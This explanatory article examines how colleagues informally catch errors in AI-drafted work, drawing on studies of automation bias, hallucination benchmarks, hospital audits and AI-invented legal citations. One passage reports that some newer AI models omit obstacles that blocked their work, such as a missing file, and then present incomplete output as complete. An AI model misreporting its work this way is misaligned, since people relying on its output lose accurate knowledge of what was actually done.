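# How experienced colleagues catch AI errors at work

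## What does it mean that colleagues catch AI errors?

Informal checking of AI-supported work means finding or fixing errors in a colleague's work without being assigned, scheduled or credited as its reviewer. It can happen wherever people pass work to one another, such as in an office where an AI model drafted a memo, a software project where it wrote the code, or a hospital where it summarised a patient's record. The checker is usually the recipient, the colleague who has to use the work. Often the recipient is also an expert colleague, who knows the subject and the setting well enough to judge the work without redoing all of it.

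### An invented case

In an invented example, a junior analyst at a retail company has to write the quarterly report on product returns. The analyst gives the sales tables to an AI model, asks for a draft, reads it for tone and sends it to a senior colleague in finance, who needs it for next year's budget. The draft gives the cost of returns in the third quarter as €3.2 million, but the correct figure is €1.1 million. The model took the total for the year so far from the wrong column.

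The senior colleague has dealt with returns for nine years and remembers that they cost about a million a quarter, so €3.2 million looks wrong to her at once. She finds the right number in the ledger and corrects the draft. Then she rewrites two later sentences explaining a sharp rise in returns that never happened. This takes twenty-five minutes. She finishes her budget and tells nobody about the error, partly because she is busy and partly because she does not want to embarrass someone new.

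The analyst now believes the draft was fine and will use the same prompt in January. The analyst's manager sees a report that took one hour instead of six. If the company tracks errors in AI-drafted documents, it records none for this report.

### Where an error can stop

There are four points at which someone could have found the wrong figure:

1. The sender, here the analyst, checks the draft before passing it on.
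2. A colleague downstream notices the error while using the work.
3. A formal reviewer finds it. Formal review is a check that a procedure requires, that a named person or role carries out and that leaves a record, such as an audit or a sign-off.
4. Someone outside finds it after release. By then it is an escaped error, one that has passed every check inside the workplace and reached a customer, patient, court or live system.

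The order varies. Some companies review a document before any colleague uses it, and many documents never get a formal review at all.

Senders don't always check AI output before passing it on. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report from their international research that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure counts people, not documents, so it doesn't show how many drafts go out unchecked. The article also gives an example of errors getting past a firm's internal checks, whatever those were. Deloitte Australia, a consulting firm, formally apologised in October 2025 over a A$440,000 report for the federal government that contained several AI-generated errors.

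Whether a check counts as informal checking or formal review depends on whether the checker was assigned to do it, and has little to do with skill. If the head of finance had named the senior colleague as reviewer of the quarterly reports, the same twenty-five minutes of checking would have been formal review. The check would also have left a record, and legal duties of human oversight generally apply to people with an assigned role of that kind.

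It also helps to distinguish between noticing, fixing and reporting an error. The senior colleague noticed and fixed the error but didn't report it, so her company got a correct budget but learned nothing about its AI model.

### Why the colleague's check stays hidden

Because nobody assigned the check, it is not in anyone's timetable, and the twenty-five minutes count as "working on the budget". Nobody recorded it either, so the company cannot tell a quarter in which the model made no mistakes from one in which a colleague quietly fixed all its mistakes. The senior colleague has little reason to write the check down, since she will get no credit for it, and reporting the error would take more of her time and might hurt the analyst's standing.

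When colleagues fix a model's errors before anyone counts them, the model looks more accurate than it is. It also looks more productive than it is, because the analyst's five saved hours are visible and the time spent on repair is not. In the invented case, the company still comes out well ahead. Real companies cannot tell whether they do too if their records contain only the savings.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in the journal *Ergonomics*, criticises current models of human-automation interaction because they tend to assume one person working with one machine, whereas complex operations involve many teams and technologies. A study of one user and one AI model leaves out the colleagues who might catch an error.

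### Older ideas about this kind of work

Sociologists had names for such work long before generative AI. Anselm Strauss, who studied hospital wards, used "articulation work" for the effort of fitting separate tasks and people together so that the whole job gets done, including getting things back on track after a surprise. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, pointed out in 1995 that the better people do many kinds of service work, the less of it the beneficiaries see, as with the corrected budget. Susan Leigh Star and Strauss argued in 1999 that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people see work only through the indicators they have chosen. They also warned that making hidden work visible can open it to surveillance.

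Research on teams treats this sort of help as a normal part of working together. Eduardo Salas, Dana Sims and Shawn Burke (2005) put mutual performance monitoring and backup behaviour among the five core components of teamwork. Members keep an eye on one another's work while doing their own, and step in when someone falters. Michelle Marks, John Mathieu and Stephen Zaccaro had earlier listed three forms of backup, which are giving a teammate feedback or coaching, helping with the task, and taking the task over. A colleague who silently corrects an error helps without giving feedback, so the teammate does not improve. AI drafts may also make monitoring harder, because a junior's own prose tends to show where they struggled, while a fluent draft from a model hides it.

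Jonathan Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, asked why so much software for "computer-supported cooperative work" (CSCW) disappointed the companies that had invested in it. One cause he identified was that the people who had to do extra work for the software were not the people who benefited from it. An automatic meeting scheduler helps the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if subordinates keep electronic calendars that they would otherwise not bother with. Recorded voice messages suit the speaker, because talking is faster than typing, but the listener can't skim them and has to type in any changes they ask for. Grudin thought managers kept approving such products because they could tell what would help people like themselves but were poor at judging how much work it would give others. AcaWiki's *Groupware and social dynamics*, a summary of his 1994 article on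 the subject, lists the disparity between work and benefit first among eight challenges for developers.

AI drafting can produce the same disparity. The clearest example is what BetterUp and Stanford researchers named workslop, AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair. In one respect this is worse than what Grudin described, because the sender can use AI without the recipient's participation. The applications he described needed everyone to take part, and they fell out of use when the burdened group held back. People could undermine a shared calendar by leaving their own empty, but a senior colleague can't ignore the draft, because she needs the report. Grudin did accept that people tolerate the imbalance in some settings, such as when everyone sends and receives equally or when the sender has higher status. Neither is likely to be true for an expert colleague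 who receives drafts from several juniors.

### Responsibility without authority

In the 1980s developers were building "expert systems", programs that offered solutions to specialised problems such as medical diagnosis. David Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, examined how a person would use a hypothetical one. The user starts a session. The machine controls data gathering and offers a solution, perhaps with a justification if the user asks. The user then accepts or overrides the solution, and remains responsible for the outcome either way.

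Woods doubted that the power to override a machine was of much practical use. If users can only accept or reject the machine's answer, they are in what he called a responsibility/authority double bind. He saw two bad ways out. Some users will always reject the output, finding or inventing grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others will stop making decisions themselves, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

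He also asked how well people can tell a machine's wrong solutions from its right ones, and reported that very little was known about this. He quoted a 1984 passage about a chip designer whose software stops with five wires unconnected. The designer is supposed to finish the job but does not know why the program placed the other parts as it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

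"Accept or reject" no longer describes the sender's position very well, because a person who works with a current AI model can edit the draft, question it or ask for another. It better describes the recipient's position. In Woods's scheme, one user supplied the data and filtered the solutions. In the invented case, the analyst supplied the data, and the senior colleague, who is responsible for a budget that includes someone else's report, did the filtering. She had not seen the prompt and may not have known that the analyst had used a model.

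Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applied the double bind to generative AI in an opinion article of November 2026. Feigh (2026), in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden*, compared the user's new job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the consequences. The article's central term is the verification burden: the time and attention that go into finding out whether AI output is right, whoever spends them. Feigh divided the burden into three parts:

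- A cognitive part. People usually know when something they are writing is finished. A checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious place to stop.
- A time part. Finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. Feigh cited research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required.
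- A motivational part. An hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, and people who work with automation that usually performs well gradually become less vigilant.

Feigh cautioned that the studies behind the article do not establish a universal verification "tax". The article is also about people who check output they asked for themselves. A recipient has less to go on, with no prompt and often no source tables, but may know the subject better. Feigh noted that the burden is heavier when AI helps people produce work beyond their own ability to evaluate, as a junior with a capable model may do. The senior colleague spotted the €3.2 million at a glance, while the analyst might have needed an hour with the ledger to reach the same doubt, so leaving the check to the expert can save the company time overall. Feigh's condition was that workers who stay accountable for AI-assisted output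 must get the time, training and authority to verify it, but an informal checker has had no time set aside for the task.

### How often current models guess

The need for someone to check would shrink if new models admitted it whenever they did not know something. Some nearly do, and others guess more often than not. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the design: 3,000 open questions, one attempt at each, and no tools, so that a model has to answer from memory. The firm's "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

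wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly and shows what the model does with them. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

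An earlier comparison shows how such a gap affects whoever receives the work. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 63% correct answers and a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Out of 100 questions, it got 63 right and about 19 wrong (51% of the remaining 37), and it declined or only partly answered 18. Argon got 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong, and declined or only partly answered about 42. The firm's overall score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was almost the same for both, 43 against 42. But the difference matters to a colleague who has to use the work, because a wrong figure is much harder to notice than a missing one unless the reader already knows the subject.

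These rates depend heavily on the test. Argon's fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. OpenAI's own measure gave a very different rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the launch announcement that the company first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2% and changed it to 2% the same day. A test of memory also differs from office work, where people give the model documents to work from. The €3.2 million in the invented case came from a misread table, a mistake that even a model that never guessed at a fact could have made.

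A recipient also doesn't normally know which model wrote the draft, and the sender may not know either. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 19 November Google had replaced Argon in its Gemini app with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. An analyst who had been using the app all autumn would have kept sending reports from it, though a different model was now writing them.

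## How does a second person notice an error the first one missed?

A second reader helps mainly by knowing things the first one didn't. In the invented case, the senior colleague caught the wrong figure because she remembered earlier quarters to compare it with, and the analyst didn't.

### What an expert recipient does

Her quickest check is to compare the draft with cases she already knows. She can sense that the draft's answer is odd without knowing the right one. The comparison takes seconds, but it catches only large errors. If the model had written €1.3 million instead of €1.1 million, she probably wouldn't have noticed.

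She also knows what a returns report normally contains, so she may notice when something is missing, such as the usual split between online and shop sales. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, which are AI programs that plan and write code with little supervision. One developer described spot-checking that the agent hadn't missed important files in an analysis.

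A second person may also have local knowledge that the model lacked. They may know, for example, that the company extended its return period in August, or that one warehouse always reports a month late. Similarly, the developers said they checked an agent's changes closely in an old codebase where many modules depend on one another, and one was sometimes stricter with the agent than with a human author. For a quick prototype, some let the agent work freely.

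Someone who reads a lot of model output also learns which kinds of claims are usually wrong. One developer described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, and used it to plan tasks. A reader can use the same knowledge to decide what to check. If the senior colleague has learned that models write decent summaries but take totals from the wrong column, she can check the totals and skim the rest. This knowledge goes out of date when the sender's app switches to a new model.

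The second person then needs a test that could confirm the suspicion. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a billing task in which an AI agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should come to zero. Someone who has handled refunds is likely to think of that test, while someone who hasn't may rerun the example and feel reassured.

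### Cues that AI drafting removes

Readers also use the writing in a colleague's work to decide where to look for errors. For example, they check rough patches in a junior colleague's own prose, but a fluent AI draft has none.

People also mark their doubts. A junior colleague writes "approx." next to a number, or leaves a comment asking someone to confirm it. A model's answer can include caveats too, but the sender may copy only the finished text and leave them in the chat. Sometimes the model gives no caveat at all. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time, and that it sounded very confident in those cases.

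A forty-page report with consistent tables used to mean that somebody had spent days with the data and had probably run into the worst mistakes along the way. A model can produce such a report in minutes, so length and polish are no longer evidence that anyone has looked at the data. Recipients can allow for this if they know that a model wrote the draft. Otherwise, they will go on treating polish as a sign of care.

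It is unclear how much the loss of these cues matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own knowledge or other evidence contradicts it. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent, confident text makes this bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

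### What the first checker misses

Three studies from 2026 show which errors people miss when they check AI output. The studies tested users of AI, not colleagues who receive a user's work, so they are better evidence about which errors reach a colleague than about how well the colleague catches them.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed the automated checks. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

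Confidence hardly varied at all. When participants handed in code with an unresolved silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Most of them had done some checking of their own, too. The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied on the automated checks alone.
- In 23, the participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
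- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never had the evidence on the screen. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference must be the time it took to make the repair.

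Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the gain. If the feedback helped, silent repair has a drawback, because analysts get no feedback when a colleague quietly corrects their errors. Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that last figure comes from only six people.

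Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows a log of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the last two, participants judged finished runs that the researchers had prepared. Their position was fairly close to that of someone who receives finished work, except that they could see the whole log.

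The second study compared ways to summarise that log. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap may not be due to the display alone. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote in their explanations that the agent's process looked reasonable.

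In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and compared this version with the ordinary log. Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new log and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but this difference isn't meaningful with only 12 people. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new log, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. They often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A recipient who never sees a log loses any help it gives, but also can't be reassured by a process that looks sensible.

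The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest why so many errors get through. The developers used four shortcuts to review an agent's finished work. They read its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. The last shortcut is the most worrying for a recipient, because it makes the sender's check weakest on the subjects where the sender most needs the AI.

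### Why omissions are hardest to see

A missing figure is harder to notice than a wrong one, which a reader can catch when it conflicts with something they know. Someone can check every sentence of a report, find them all true, and still not learn that the report leaves out a whole region. To notice the omission, they must already have their own list of what the report should cover. A participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly complained that they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

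In their first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

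Newer AI models still sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although they scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary office work. Suppose the September sales file won't open, and the model writes the quarterly report from July and August without mentioning it. The sender might find the failed step in the log, but the recipient can only notice that the quarter's figures look low.

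In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) directly compared an AI system's missed cancers with its false alarms in mammography. They asked 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme to interpret the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set in which the AI had made many errors, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms in 14 healthy cases.

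The median reader caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working without AI, but only 39% when using it. When the AI wrongly flagged healthy cases, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% without AI. The readers seem to have discounted the AI's wrong marks but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account of the full paper, quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false alarms.

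Both changes could also have happened simply because the readers had become less willing to call women back for further tests in the second round. The AI round always came second, so the design can't rule this out.

### Does experience protect?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than beginners. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

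| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got over half the cases wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how the readers would have done without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was also simulated, so it is risky to apply the percentages to a hospital.

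A later experiment with real software found that experience gave stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers confidently dismissed these spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers dismissed them in 19 of 30 readings both times.

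There were only three readers at each level, and the experiment tested false alarms, not missed aneurysms. Many of the readers assumed the software had been tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. Misses of that kind hurt the performance of the NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Taib and colleagues gave no breakdown by experience, so the longest-serving readers may have been affected less than the rest. Together, the two experiments suggest that experts are good at rejecting an AI system's false findings but much worse at noticing what it misses. This is only a reasonable guess, because one experiment had nine readers and the other had ten.

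A recent study from Milan also suggests that radiologists can be misled by AI errors. They followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants who knew Python better fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Expertise also doesn't carry over well to neighbouring subjects. Thirteen of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had programmed for seven years or more, yet some of them simply trusted the agent when it used a library they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing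 every line and finding that the code "looked legit". By the same logic, the senior colleague is a good check on the cost of returns but may be no better than the analyst at checking a paragraph about consumer law in the same report.

### How much a second check adds

The number of errors that get past both people is

errors present × sender's miss rate × colleague's miss rate on what the sender missed.

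Suppose a batch of AI drafts contains 100 errors and the sender misses 40. If a colleague then misses 30% of those 40, 12 errors remain. If she tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the sender, she may miss 60% of them, and 24 remain. Her check is useful in both cases, but the overlap doubles the number of errors left.

Putting the colleague's general miss rate into the formula makes the review look more effective than it is. The sender has already removed the easy errors, so the ones that reach her are harder to catch than average.

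Say 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard. The sender misses 5 of the easy ones and 35 of the hard ones, 40 in all. The colleague misses 5% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones, so she would miss 30% if she checked all 100. Of the 40 that reach her, she misses about 20, or half. Her miss rate rises because some errors are harder for everyone, as the range from 8% to 75% in the programming tasks suggests. This happens even though neither person has influenced the other and they share no special blind spot.

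More errors also get past both people if the sender checks less carefully because a careful colleague will read the draft anyway. If the sender then misses 80 errors instead of 40, and the colleague still misses 30% of those, 24 remain, as many as when both people tended to miss the same kinds of error.

None of the studies above measured the overlap, because each tested people one at a time. It should be smaller when the colleague has her own evidence, as the senior colleague did with the ledger and her memory of past quarters, and larger when both people rely on the same dashboard or the sender passes on the model's explanation with its answer. One of the developers ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the agents tend to make different mistakes.

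## How many AI errors do colleagues catch, and why does nobody keep count?

None of the experiments above shows what share of AI errors colleagues catch in ordinary work, and there may be no study that does. Someone would have to independently check all the AI-supported work that people pass on, and also count the errors colleagues catch, which they seldom write down. Researchers have counted the errors in AI-written medical notes and the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that nobody reviewed, but neither count includes the errors a colleague noticed and fixed. The nearest thing to a detection rate, the share of all errors that a check finds, comes from hospital prescribing software that did not involve AI.

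### What hospital audits found

For *The safety of electronic prescribing* (2013), Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues audited 629 admissions at two Sydney teaching hospitals that had recently moved from paper to electronic medication charts. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the charts daily. They found 1,164 prescribing errors and attributed 493 to the software, meaning that its design had very probably contributed and that a gap in the doctor's knowledge was an unlikely cause. The most common kind was picking the wrong line in a drop-down menu. One order was for an 80 mg tablet of oxycodone, a strong painkiller, when the intended dose was 50 mg.

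Ward staff had detected 66 of the 493 errors, or 13%, before the auditors looked. Hospital pharmacists had found 34 of these, and other staff had found 32. Only 11 of the 493 errors were potentially serious, and staff had found 3 of those.

The true rate could be higher than 13%. The auditors could count a catch only if the chart showed some sign of it, so they would have missed a nurse who spotted a wrong time and gave the drug at the right one. Because the audit was daily, staff also had little time to find an error before the auditors did. Since nearly all the errors were minor, staff may have noticed some and left them uncorrected.

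On the other hand, the auditors must have missed some errors, which would make the total larger and the rate lower. The figure also covers more than informal checking. Reviewing charts is part of a hospital pharmacist's job, and without the pharmacists' 34 catches the rate drops to 6.5%. Even the lower rate includes errors nurses found in routine checks before giving a drug.

Two larger audits focused on errors that could hurt someone, whatever their cause. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues) examined 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals, and *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues) examined 7,785 at two Australian children's hospitals. Both also checked how many of the errors had an incident report, the form staff are supposed to file when something goes wrong.

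| Errors the auditors counted | Detected by staff | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 493 errors due to prescribing software | 13% | no figure |
| 539 clinically important errors | 22% | 1.3% |
| 2,224 potentially serious errors, children's hospitals | 26% | 1.1% |

Staff missed around three-quarters of the errors that mattered most. At the children's hospitals, they detected 7 of the 40 prescribing errors that harmed a patient.

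These low rates seem to clash with what hospital staff believe. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 people at three Sydney hospitals, 15 of them clinicians and 10 from the teams that run the electronic records. The interviewees said that software-related errors are found mainly by front-line clinicians. Pharmacists notice them when they review medications, and nurses when they check an order before giving the drug. Some interviewees said nurses find this hard because they have to work out from the record what the doctor meant to prescribe.

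Both findings can be true, because clinicians may find most of the errors that anybody finds and still miss most of the errors there are. Hospital staff see only the errors that came to light, so they can't tell how many were missed. The pharmacist who picked the first candidates at each hospital also looked for people who knew the record system well, and those people may have been more alert to its errors than their colleagues.

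Applying the 13% to AI drafts in an office would be a mistake. A paragraph about market trends has no equivalent of a standard dose to check it against, so an AI error there should be harder to see than an error in a drug order. But a colleague building a budget on a report probably reads it more closely than staff on a busy ward read a routine order. The audits are more useful as a warning about method, because hospitals train their staff to look for errors and still needed outside auditors to discover how many they missed.

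### A newsroom where an editor did count

One small study counted AI errors that the sender missed and someone else caught. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed a university newsroom for 14 weeks while five student journalists made short news videos for TikTok. The students used a tool built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to turn web articles into scripts. They could choose, regenerate and edit a script before filming it. An editor from the research team then decided whether to publish the video.

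In the first versions of 26 videos, the editor found 15 major errors, each requiring a full reshoot, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones to the AI tool. The students had accepted all of these, even though they had to speak the lines on camera. When asked why they had kept odd phrases such as "a comedy of wonders", they typically said it had seemed OK. Two professional television journalists who tried the tool for four weeks also accepted poor suggestions.

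Most of the errors came from the tool, but the students used it for 20 of the 26 videos, so the count doesn't show that AI scripts were worse than the students' own. Few of the errors were factual. The most common major error was a tone so cheerful that the news sounded like an advertisement. The editor's check was also a formal review, and the study didn't count the errors she missed.

Still, she asked the students where each error had come from, so she could separate the tool's errors from theirs, and she told them what was wrong. An informal checker usually can't do either. Every student's first video needed a full reshoot, but by the end two of the five had brought her videos that needed no changes. Wang and colleagues link the improvement to criticism from the editor and the group, as well as to practice with the tool.

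### Errors that outsiders find

AI errors that become public are easier to count than those that colleagues catch. Courts publish their decisions, and Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, collects those about citations or other material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin largely credits to better AI models and tools.

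That may be right, but the number of escaped errors depends on how many citations AI invents and what share of them people catch before filing, so a fall could also mean that more lawyers now look up every case. As recently as June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) described the number of affected filings as growing from year to year. Some errors also never appear in court decisions. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent to check citations, and it found several errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models existed.

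Most of the filings probably never passed through a colleague's hands. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributed 64% of 100 British entries to people representing themselves in court and 18% to lawyers or law firms. The list includes suspected and disputed cases. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases in which an attorney had filed the errors, and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms. This may be partly because a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to notice an invented case. But small firms also do a great deal of the legal work in the United States, and without knowing how much of it involves AI, we can't tell whether they let through more errors than large firms do.

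None of these totals shows who noticed the errors. In individual cases, sometimes the other side's lawyers caught them and sometimes the judge did. In the first well-known case, in 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions when the opposing side and the court challenged them, and submitted copies that ChatGPT had written. In a trademark case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself discovered the errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

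AI errors got past a workplace full of potential checkers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm. In April 2026 the firm apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained invented citations. Lawyers from an opposing firm had found them, and the list of corrections ran to three pages (ABA Journal, *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*). The partner told the judge in a letter that he learned of the errors a week after the firm filed the motion (reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The firm had rules on the use of AI, but somebody hadn't followed them. A secondary review also failed, according to Mukunda (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*. There is no public record of how many colleagues read the motion informally before it went to court, or what they caught.

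Opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to find errors than any colleague, since an invented case can discredit the other side, but they also miss some. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, opposing counsel learned of the fabrications only after the court raised the matter. In another California case, ABA Journal reports, neither counsel nor the trial court noticed the invented material. Several American courts have recently faulted lawyers for missing fake citations in an opponent's brief. These lawyers may escape sanctions but can still be denied the relief they asked for.

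Everyone who handled Deloitte's A$440,000 report before publication also missed an error in it. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Like the senior colleague who spotted the €3.2 million, he already knew roughly what should have been there. But he worked for neither Deloitte nor the government department that commissioned the report, and the department had already put it online.

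These cases show that colleagues and formal reviewers miss AI errors, but not how often. If a junior lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, no database records the error.

### Why workplaces have no records

People who catch an error usually have something more urgent to do than record it. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, described how 26 nurses at nine hospitals dealt with problems during a shift, such as missing supplies or incomplete information. The nurses mostly did whatever it took to keep caring for the patient and seldom raised the cause with anyone who could remove it. Tucker and Edmondson called the quick fix first-order problem solving and work on the cause second-order problem solving. In their account, the problems didn't reach managers because of qualities that hospitals admire, such as the ability to solve problems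 without help, rather than because of laziness.

The study was more about failures of supply and organisation than colleagues' mistakes, but the same habit would explain why the senior colleague corrected the report and went back to her budget. Some people may not even think of such a fix as an event. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed nurses over 91 shifts at two Australian hospitals to see how they got around obstacles in an electronic medication system. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely seen on the wards. The researchers point out that nurses who are used to solving problems alone may not recognise a workaround as one, or think it worth mentioning. A survey asking office workers how many AI errors they fixed last month would have the same problem.

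Reporting also takes time and mostly benefits other people, the same disparity Grudin saw in groupware. Even a well-established reporting system doesn't solve this. Staff at the children's hospitals had detected 580 of the potentially serious prescribing errors, but only 25 had an incident report, so staff reported at most one in 23 of the errors they caught. A member of a hospital records team told Kinlay and colleagues that nothing alerted the team to such errors and that it depended on clinicians to report them. The team did get a monthly list of corrections that pharmacists had entered in the course of their work, which required no extra effort from clinicians. The edit history of a shared document gives offices a similar record, but it doesn't show which edits fixed an error and which were a matter of taste.

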